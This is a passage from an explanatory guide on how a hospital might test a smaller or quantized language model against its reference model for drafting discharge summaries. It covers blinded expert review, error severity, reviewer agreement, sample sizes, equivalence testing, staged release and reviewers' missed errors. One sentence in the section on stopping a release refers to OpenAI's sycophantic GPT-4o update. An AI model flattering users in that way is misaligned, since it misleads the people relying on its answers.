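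Before anyone reads a draft, the hospital should write down which measure it will use to decide, how much worse the smaller model can do on it, how many cases the test needs and who can stop the release. Otherwise, it could look at the results and then choose the measure that favours the cheaper model.

### Choose real cases, and extra ones where errors cost most

The test cases should come from the hospital's own recent discharges. On *MedArena* (2026), a website where clinicians try out models on their own questions, only a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that medical benchmarks test. Most concerned tasks such as choosing a treatment, writing documentation or communicating with patients. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, which tested six models on French-language records from a Swiss hospital, also proposes that each institution run its own evaluation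 before deployment.

A random sample would consist mostly of routine stays. The hospital therefore sorts its discharges by type and takes extra cases of the rare and risky ones:

| Type of stay | Share of discharges | Cases if in proportion | Cases in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and routine | 70% | 210 | 120 |
| Long, with several departments | 20% | 60 | 80 |
| Change to a high-risk medicine | 8% | 24 | 60 |
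| Transplant | 2% | 6 | 40 |

Extra risky cases raise the overall error rate, so the hospital has to correct for them. Suppose reviewers find serious errors in 1, 2, 6 and 4 of the smaller model's drafts, from the top row to the bottom. That is 13 in 300, or 4.3%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the hospital multiplies each type's error rate by its share of discharges and adds the results:

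0.70 × 1/120 + 0.20 × 2/80 + 0.08 × 6/60 + 0.02 × 4/40 = 2.1%

The 10% rate for high-risk medicines is more useful than either total, because it shows where the model needs help.

Clinicians know best which types of case matter, but they shouldn't pick the individual cases, since they may choose the memorable ones. The hospital can instead draw cases at random within each type, then add some that are likely to have gone wrong. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had experts check the answer keys for a random 10% of new test questions, plus a sample of those that at least one of two strong models had got wrong. The random cases are essential. For *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed 78 answers that an automatic grader had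 marked wrong and 38 cases in which rewording the question had changed whether the answer was right. That review could show how serious the known errors were, but not how many errors the grader had missed.

The smaller model should also have its own instructions, and the hospital should refine them on cases that are not in the review. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), physicians and data scientists improved the instructions for GPT-4 using 43 hospital stays and kept 9 others for the final test. Physicians refused to sign 47% of the summaries in the first round and 18% in the next. Part of the improvement may be due to a new answer option, "yes, with minor changes".

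Finally, experts should give the models records in the same form as in real use. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used notes with names and other details removed. The most common kind of invention in GPT-4's summaries was text that filled these gaps, which would not happen with complete notes.

### Hide the models and show the drafts in pairs

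For each case, reviewers see one draft from each model side by side, labelled A and B, in the same layout and without any automatic scores. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) is a good template. Two researchers with expertise in medical summaries compared 50 pairs. Each reviewer saw each system first equally often, and the two reviewers saw each pair in opposite orders, so a habit of favouring the left-hand draft would cancel out. The main question, fixed in advance, was which summary was more faithful to the facts.

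Reviewers may still work out from their length which drafts came from the same model. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median summary was 370 words for GPT-3.5 and 235 for GPT-4. Cutting the drafts to equal length would remove a real difference between the models. A better approach is to ask reviewers at the end to guess which model wrote which drafts, then check whether those who guessed well gave different verdicts.

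Reviewers also need the patient's record. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rate 292 pairs of summaries, one by GPT-4o and one by a physician. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing who had written which summary. The clinicians reported no invented information, but they didn't have the full records, so they could have missed plausible inventions.

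When reviewers check a model's discharge summary, they can't use the summary a physician wrote at the time in place of the patient's record. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) split 200 physicians' summaries into 33,522 single facts and used a language model to look for each one in the patient's earlier notes. The language model found support for only 18.8%. The rest may come from decisions made at discharge, conversations or the physician's reasoning. A model that reproduced every supported fact would therefore match less than a fifth of the facts in the physicians' summaries. If the notes contain no follow-up plan, reviewers shouldn't count its absence from the draft as the model's error, though the physician who edits the draft will have to add one.

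Asking experts which of two side-by-side drafts is better gives too little information about safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected preferences and separate safety ratings from clinicians around the world. Clinicians rated the preferred answer no safer than the other in 46% of the 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness ratings, and less safe in 4%. They rarely preferred the more dangerous answer, but they rated the two answers equally in most of that 46%, so something other than safety must have decided many of their choices. On *MedArena*, clinicians cited depth, detail and clarity more often than accuracy as reasons for their preferences.

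Adding several ratings together can also hide a loss. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, GPT-4o's summaries were less complete than the physicians' but more concise, and both sets had a median total of 14 out of 15. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of GPT-4o's. Both rejected nine of GPT-4o's summaries and none of the physicians'.

For every pair, the hospital therefore asks the reviewer to list the errors in each draft, to say whether they would sign it as it is, after minor changes or not at all, and to choose which draft they would rather start from. Carenzo and colleagues used the question about signing as their main measure. One advantage is that physicians already make this decision every day.

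### Record the kind and severity of each error

Williams and colleagues used an error log to compare GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-3.5. Both models summarised the same 100 emergency visits, and two emergency physicians in training checked each summary against the original note, section by section. They recorded three kinds of error: inaccuracies, which contradict the note; hallucinations, which add something the note doesn't contain; and omissions of relevant information.

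| Summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| at least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| at least one omission | 47% | 50% |
| no error | 33% | 10% |

Both models are old, and GPT-3.5 is not a compressed GPT-4. But a hospital that had switched from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 would have known from this table to look for wrong facts and to expect omissions to be about as common as before.

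A senior physician then scored how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was only 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, GPT-4 invented a diagnosis of vertigo, likely due to a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. Because a few dangerous errors barely move an average, the hospital should count serious errors separately. It also needs severity scores for both models. Williams and colleagues scored only GPT-4's errors, so we can't tell from their study whether GPT-3.5's were more dangerous.

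One of the hospital's 60 medication cases might look like this. The patient came in with a bleed while taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The team lowered the daily dose from 5 mg to 3 mg and ordered a blood test in three days. A reviewer logs these errors:

| Draft | Section | Kind | Error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicines | Inaccuracy | Gives the old dose, 5 mg | Serious |
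| A | Follow-up | Omission | Leaves out the blood test | Serious |
| B | Examination | Omission | Leaves out a long-known heart murmur | Minor |

Draft A is shorter and reads better, and a reviewer in a hurry might prefer it. It came from the smaller model.

A trial run shows whether reviewers understand the form, and it can be very small. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* tested GPT-4o and a quantized 3-billion-parameter model, and the first of its three rounds of physician review covered only three patients.

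### Measure how far the experts agree

Two physicians review each pair independently. Suppose that for 100 drafts their verdicts on whether there is a serious error are as follows:

| | Second physician: serious | Second physician: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: serious | 2 | 3 |
| First physician: not serious | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 of 100 drafts, which sounds excellent. But each flagged only 5, so they would have agreed on about 90.5% by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

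kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The physicians agreed on two of the eight drafts that at least one of them flagged. Kappa can be low because errors are rare, so the hospital should report the full table with it. Rare errors can also raise the percent agreement in published studies. Williams and colleagues report initial agreement of 92 to 96%, but most sections of most summaries contained no error.

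A third physician can settle the disagreements, but the hospital should keep the original verdicts. Discussion will resolve a disagreement that arose because one reviewer overlooked the warfarin dose. If the reviewers disagree about whether a missing blood test is serious, the definition needs revising, or there may be no single right answer. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, four medical experts still disagreed after discussing the summaries they had judged.

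### Kaplan's measurement design

Some of the difference between two drafts may be ordinary variation between runs. Kaplan designed an experiment to separate this variation from the effect of running a model more cheaply. He tested several cost-saving methods, including quantization, on Qwen2.5-7B and then on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment used 220 prompts of five types. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, rated each answer separately on a 7-point scale, where 7 meant complete and correct, 4 meant a real problem such as a clear factual error, and 1 meant unusable.

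The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and each optimized version answered it once. An optimized version's score on a prompt is its rating minus the average rating of the unmodified model's two answers. If those two answers get 7 and 6 and the 3-bit version's answer gets 5, the score is 5 − 6.5 = −1.5. If the unmodified model answered only once, an unusually good answer would make every optimized version look worse on that prompt.

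The second reference answer also provides a null condition, where the true difference is zero, because two runs of the same model should get the same average rating however harsh or odd the judge is. The measured difference was −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). The interval includes zero, so the measurement passed.

Kaplan used speculative decoding as another null condition to test the software. In this method, a faster model proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict rule for accepting tokens, the final text has the same probabilities as text from the full model alone, so any difference in quality points to a fault in the set-up. This check exposed two faults during development. In the final runs, the quality difference was +0.05 on Qwen and −0.14 on Llama. The Llama result was small but significantly below zero, and Kaplan could not fully explain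 it.

A measurement that always reads zero would pass both checks, so Kaplan also included two versions he already knew were worse. Both versions skipped many of the model's layers, and they had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. This time they lost 1.07 and 1.67 points. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, though the change in conditions made the losses larger.

Kaplan decided before the run that a difference of less than 0.3 points would not matter in practice. He called a version equivalent to the original only if the 90% interval for its score lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. The number of prompts follows from the precision he wanted. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the half-width of a 95% interval with 220 prompts is

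1.96 × 0.84 / √220 = 0.11

An interval of ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts, and one of ±0.2 about 70. These are the results for Qwen:

| Prompts | Number | 4-bit | Verdict on 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 40 | −0.04 | Equivalent | −0.09 |
| Explanations in English | 40 | +0.09 | Equivalent | −0.46 |
| Short Python functions | 60 | −0.06 | Equivalent | −0.84 |
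| Explanations in Chinese | 40 | −0.16 | Undetermined | −0.91 |
| Hard problems | 40 | +0.24 | Undetermined | −1.11 |
| All | 220 | +0.01 | Equivalent | −0.70 |

The 4-bit version was equivalent to the original overall, while the 3-bit version lost about 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on the hard set. Kaplan describes the hard set as multi-step mathematics in his abstract, but 13 of its 40 items were programming tasks. Of the 27 mathematical problems, the original solved 19 in one run and 15 in the other, the 4-bit version solved 18, and the 3-bit version solved 12.

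The arithmetic ratings are not very informative, because the original model got a 7 on every problem, and small differences between correct answers can't show up at the top of the scale. A program that checked the answers confirmed that the 3-bit model could still do arithmetic, with one of 40 outcomes changed. On Llama, the same 3-bit method lowered ratings by 1.84 points overall and 3.11 on Python functions, but again by very little on arithmetic, 0.09 points. Experts who tested only word problems would have approved both 3-bit models.

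These figures apply to two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and to one 3-bit method, which does not use sample text to decide which weights to protect. The design is useful for testing many other models and methods.

### What changes when experts replace the LLM judge

The hospital can copy most of this. It has the reference model write a second draft for 60 of its cases and mixes these pairs of reference drafts in with the 300 real pairs. Reviewers should prefer the left and right drafts about equally often. If they choose the left draft in 42 of the 60 pairs, they have a habit of favouring the left. These pairs also show how often two drafts by the same model differ in serious errors, which the hospital can compare with the rate in the real pairs. The models must run with their normal settings. If the hospital switches off randomness in daily use, the two reference drafts may be nearly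 identical, and the hospital will learn little from this check.

Experts are less consistent than Kaplan's judge. When the judge rated the same text twice, its ratings varied with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, and most of the noise came from the model's own variation between runs. If the figure for physicians were 0.8, the standard deviation of the scores would rise from 0.84 to about 1.25, and the same precision would take about 500 cases instead of 220. Having two physicians rate every case would lower that to about 340 cases but require 680 sets of ratings. Adding cases is therefore the more efficient way to measure average quality, though a second physician is worth the time for finding rare, serious errors.

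An LLM judge has no memory of earlier answers when it evaluates the next one, but a physician who has just read one draft will remember it when reading another on the same patient. This is a reason to present the drafts in pairs instead of spreading them out. Physicians also differ in strictness, so the same physician should judge both drafts of a case.

The bound of 0.3 doesn't transfer either, since a 5 from a physician may not mean the same as a 5 from a language model. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinician judged 50 discharge summaries to be 79.0% complete on average, while eleven language models gave the same summaries averages between 54.9% and 74.2%. The hospital's physicians have to decide for themselves which loss would matter to patients. A limit on serious errors will probably mean more to them than a limit set as a fraction of a rating point.

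### How many cases are enough?

The number of pairs needed to detect a preference depends on d, its distance from an even 50%:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a 45 to 55 preference, where d is 0.05, the hospital needs about 780 pairs. A 40 to 60 preference requires about 200 pairs. With its 300 pairs, the hospital can reliably detect a preference of about 42 to 58.

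Ties raise these numbers. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, experts comparing an 8-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o called the two equally factual 22% of the time. At that rate, it takes 1,000 comparisons to get 780 decided pairs. A second physician's verdict on the same pair doesn't count as another pair.

The experts who checked test questions for Islam and colleagues needed about 24 minutes per question. If a pair of discharge summaries takes as long, having two physicians review each of 360 pairs will take 288 hours in total, or 36 hours for each of eight physicians.

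Serious errors need their own calculation, because a review may well find none. Suppose 300 cases drawn in proportion to normal work contain no serious error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

If 1% of a model's discharge drafts contained a serious error, a review of 300 drafts would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, so a clean review can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At 1,000 discharges a week, that could mean ten serious errors. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as 3/n. A review of 40 transplant cases could find no serious errors even if about 7% of such drafts contained one. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the limit for the 300 cases doubles to 2%.

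Carenzo and colleagues had only nine cases in their final test, and a physician refused to sign one of the summaries, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. They present the result as showing that the method is feasible, and call for a larger study.

### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two models were equally good. With few cases, almost no result would be surprising, so a small enough study will find no significant difference between any two models. To show equivalence, the hospital has to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

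A non-significant difference does not show that two sets of summaries are equally good. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated the usefulness of summaries of medical papers out of 10. Expert-written summaries averaged 8.14 and Claude Sonnet's averaged 7.34. The paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05), but a gap of 0.80 with that p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 1.62. The data are compatible with a negligible difference, but they fit a 1.5-point advantage for the experts slightly better. Mehri and colleagues call their two sets of summaries comparable partly because the totals did not differ significantly (p = 0.34), but they did not test the totals for equivalence.

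Suppose reviewers prefer the smaller model's draft in 141 of the hospital's 300 pairs, or 47%. The 95% confidence interval, about 41% to 53%, includes 50%, so the difference between the models is not statistically significant. But if the hospital decided beforehand that the smaller model must win at least 45% of the time, it can't yet approve the switch, because the true rate could be as low as 41%.

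The hospital doesn't have enough cases to prove that the models are equivalent. If the models are truly equal, it needs about 860 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that experts prefer the smaller model in 45 to 55% of them. If the hospital doesn't mind the smaller model being better, it only needs to show that experts prefer it at least 45% of the time, which takes about 620 pairs. With 300 pairs, the correct conclusion may be "undetermined".

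Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit version was indistinguishable from the original in every type of prompt, but in his table the Qwen results for Chinese and the hard problems are undetermined. The interval for Chinese runs from −0.42 to +0.10, so a loss larger than his limit of 0.3 remains possible.

### Turn confirmed failures into automatic tests

The review has found one draft with an old warfarin dose. Before calling this a gap, the hospital should check whether the error recurs by running both models on 20 other records in which the team changed a dose during the stay. Suppose the smaller model gives the old dose in 6 and the reference model in none. If the models were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

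A program can now repeat the check without a physician. It looks in the draft for the medicines and doses listed in the hospital's prescription system and reports any that differ. The hospital runs the program whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the software. The test set should cover different medicines and ways of recording a change, because otherwise a developer could fix only the warfarin case. Keeping a few records hidden from the developers helps detect such narrow fixes.

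Some failures, such as describing a suspected diagnosis as certain, are hard to check with a program and may need an LLM judge. The hospital should first test the judge on drafts that physicians have already marked. Comparing overall scores isn't enough because, as *CareTransition-Audit* points out, a model can give a plausible total while disagreeing with the clinician about which items are missing. A physician should also check the test items. An expert inspected a random sample of machine-learning questions that Islam and colleagues had generated with language models and found that 3% had errors in their answers.

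Even with a confirmed gap, the hospital could still use the smaller model if it had ordinary software insert the list of medicines, or kept the larger model for patients whose doses have changed. After either change, physicians should review new cases, since the automatic test covers only the failure they already know about.

### Release in stages

At first, the smaller model writes drafts in the background while physicians keep using the reference model's drafts. Reviewers check a random sample every week. This exposes the smaller model to new cases and the hospital's real software without risk to patients.

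Next, one ward uses the smaller model's drafts, and the hospital keeps the old model ready so that it can switch back the same day. Reviewers can then see what happens when a busy physician edits the draft, which the blinded review could not measure. Mehri and colleagues deliberately evaluated unedited summaries and left editing to a follow-up study. The number of corrections is useful but ambiguous, because few corrections may mean good drafts or careless reading. Reviewers should therefore check some signed summaries against the records as well.

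The length of each stage should depend on the number of cases. A ward with 50 discharges a week needs six weeks to reach 300, and may see no transplant patients in that time. Other wards follow one at a time, leaving the riskiest types of hospital stay until last. Physicians also need a simple way to report a bad draft, with the record and settings saved so that someone can reproduce it.

### Who can stop the release?

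Experts and scores will sometimes disagree, as they did before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A hospital that had set a minimum total score would face the same problem with the results from Mehri and colleagues, because the totals were equal but reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries outright.

One argument for letting experts stop a release is that a physician may recognise a danger nobody thought to measure. The people who run the project also gain from finishing it, which gives them a reason to trust good scores. But experts can be wrong, and a single reviewer who dislikes AI drafts could block every change. Delay also means the hospital keeps paying for the old model, which makes errors too, and keeps sending records outside.

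A reasonable rule is to stop the release if a second physician confirms a serious error that the smaller model makes more often than the larger one, and to resume only after someone has fixed the cause or excluded the affected cases. If a reviewer only has a feeling that something is wrong, the release should pause for a fixed time, say two weeks, while reviewers examine more cases like the ones that raised the concern. The feeling alone shouldn't block the release permanently, but good scores on other tasks aren't enough to dismiss it.

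A named senior clinician should have the power to stop the release. This person shouldn't report to the project's manager or be responsible for its budget. If the hospital's leadership overrules this person, it should give its reasons in writing. These are recommendations based on the cases above. None of the studies compared hospitals or companies with different rules for stopping a release.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

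The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations consult domain experts and users when choosing what to measure and when judging whether a system works as intended where it is deployed. It also recommends that people who did not develop the system take part in regular assessments, and that someone be responsible for switching the system off if its results are inconsistent with its intended use.

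The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A tool that drafts discharge summaries may fall outside these duties. AI in medical devices can count as high-risk, but Mehri and colleagues state that their tool is not a medical device under current European rules because it supports documentation, not diagnosis or treatment. Neither text requires a blinded comparison or sets a number of cases or an acceptable error rate, so the hospital must decide these itself.

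## What do expert reviewers miss?

An expert review counts only the errors that the experts notice, and experts overlook many. In a simulation of everyday work, physicians who edited AI-drafted messages to patients missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. The hospital in the discharge-summary example should therefore test its reviewers as well as its models. Most of the evidence comes from people who used a large model's output in simulated work, and none comes from a blinded comparison of a smaller model with its reference model.

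### Errors that physicians left in

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: misspelling a medicine's name, giving outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missing signs of a possible blood clot, and treating a child's dangerous diabetes complication as a stomach bug.

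PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. For each error, 35 to 45% of the physicians sent the draft unchanged. At least another 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

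The study covered only 20 physicians and four errors, too few to give a miss rate for medicine in general. The physicians were also handling simulated messages and hadn't been asked to list errors, as they would be in a planned review. Human checking has done much better in other work. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes written by speech recognition. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, which may make it easier to spot than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

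### Estimating the errors that remain

Detection rates differ this much between tasks, so the hospital has to measure its own, which it can do with planted errors. A physician who isn't one of the reviewers takes drafts that colleagues have carefully checked and changes a dose, deletes a follow-up test or adds a false diagnosis. The changes should imitate errors that earlier reviews found. The reviewers know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. The hospital keeps these drafts out of patients' records.

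Suppose the reviewers find 60% of the planted errors. In 400 ordinary outputs, they report 12 errors. The estimate is then

errors present ≈ errors reported / detection rate = 12 / 0.60 = 20

About eight errors have escaped, and the error rate is nearer 5% than the 3% that the reviewers reported. This calculation needs several assumptions:

- *The reported errors are real.* If three of the 12 are false alarms, the estimate falls to 9 / 0.60 = 15.
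- *Planted errors are as easy to find as real ones.* If the planted errors are cruder, the true detection rate is below 60% and more than 20 errors were present.
- *The planted errors are of the same kinds as the real ones.* Suppose half of the planted errors are wrong doses, of which reviewers find 80%, and half are omissions, of which they find 40%. The average is still 60%. But if the 12 reports consist of 4 wrong doses and 8 omissions, the estimate is 4 / 0.80 + 8 / 0.40 = 25.
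- *The reviewers work in the same way throughout.* If they recognise the test drafts and read them more carefully, the measured rate will be too high.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many real errors are present. Suppose reviewers report 12 real errors. If they also find 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 39 to 78%, so the total number of real errors could be from 15 to 31. If they find 60 of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to between 17 and 24. Neither range includes the chance variation in the 12 reports of real errors.

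A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of faulty responses the reviewers catch. Before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, physicians tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The other 0.4% is about 28 responses if each conversation counts once. If the physicians noticed only one faulty response in three, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, the true number would be about 83, or 1.2%. This illustrates how much the result depends on the reviewers, but it isn't an estimate for ChatGPT because the two tasks are different.

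### Seeing the model's answer first

Experts may miss an error because the model's answer has influenced their own. This over-reliance on a machine's advice is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

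Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases where it received faulty advice.

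NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model, so the harm to those who read the faulty advice may have been even greater. Because both groups could get advice from the model, the trial shows how much worse physicians do with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

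| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion, so a hospital can't assume that its senior physicians will catch wrong suggestions.

One remedy is for reviewers to answer independently before they see the model's answer. For a discharge summary, the reviewer reads the record and lists what any safe summary must contain, such as current doses and outstanding tests, before she opens the two drafts. If her list includes a blood test that neither draft mentions, she is likely to notice the omission. This takes extra time, so the hospital could reserve it for high-risk cases and a random sample of the others.

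There is little evidence that answering before seeing the model's answer prevents over-reliance on it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. The exercise compared each student's two rankings, so it doesn't show whether answering first had this effect. Recording both answers does show when someone has abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one.

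Warnings on individual cases may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, those who saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy reasoned significantly better than those who saw the recommendations alone. But people can come to depend on the warnings. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no such software. If reviewers are given an automatic dose check, the hospital should therefore plant some errors that the check can't detect.

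### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experts can badly misjudge how well they work with a model, so asking them is easier than measuring it but less reliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR with 16 software developers. The developers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools.

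The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The working times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so their records contradicted their overall impression.

The slowdown may no longer apply. In August 2025, METR began another trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. The 95% intervals run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the recruits, so both include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The real speedup is probably larger.

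In a review of a smaller model, the gap between impression and measurement matters more than the direction of the effect. A physician who says the new drafts save her time, or that she would have noticed a wrong dose, may be wrong on either point. In a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The hospital should time the editing, plant errors to test whether physicians catch them, and use the physicians' impressions to decide what to investigate.

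### How often experts disagree

Reviewers may also disagree about whether something is an error. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians judge whether a model's answer meets criteria such as advising emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them.

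Much of the agreement in the remaining 77.5% of cases would be expected by chance. Physicians judged that the criterion was met 77.0% of the time, so two physicians who gave that verdict at random at the same rate would agree in about 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which the hospital already uses for its own reviewers, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement reviewers achieve. Here it is roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36, though some cases had more than two judges, which makes this figure approximate.

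Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. The table compares the hospital's earlier 100 drafts, in which errors were rare, with another 100 in which they are common:

| | Both report an error | Only one does | Neither does | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | 2 | 6 | 92 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| Errors are common | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |

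The physicians disagree on six drafts both times. Their agreement exceeds chance by 3.5 of a possible 9.5 points when errors are rare, and by 44 of a possible 50 when errors are common. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians gave identical scores 83 to 87% of the time, yet kappa was 0.00 to 0.18 because nearly all the scores were high. A low kappa can result from a lack of variety in the cases rather than careless reviewers.

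The same effect appears with smaller models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark answers to 200 medical questions. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and 82.9% of those from the 27-billion-parameter version. But kappa was slightly lower for the smaller model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Most of the smaller model's answers were wrong, so the physicians would often have agreed by chance.

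Agreement also varies with the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed 77% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on cases from an emergency department. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. For *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, three or more physicians write and revise the scoring criteria for each conversation. This can settle differences over what to look for, but a physician may still overlook an error that the criteria cover.

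Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient reviewers would probably do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to consistent differences between physicians, and excluding the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. Giving reviewers the full record should help, but they will still disagree about many borderline cases.

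### What a second reader adds

Reviewers can agree with each other and still miss errors. Two physicians who both overlook an old warfarin dose agree perfectly. If each physician independently catches 60% of errors, both will miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). If each independently misses two thirds, the rate in the study by Biro and colleagues, both will miss 44%.

Two reviewers' findings can overlap very little. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians read 1,020 Japanese scoring criteria that another specialist had already revised. Between them, they requested changes to 65 criteria. Their overall agreement of 93.7% implies that they gave the same verdict on only about one of those 65. Some requests concerned wording or the number of points, so not all 65 were errors that the specialist had missed. But either physician alone would have left out many of the changes that the pair requested.

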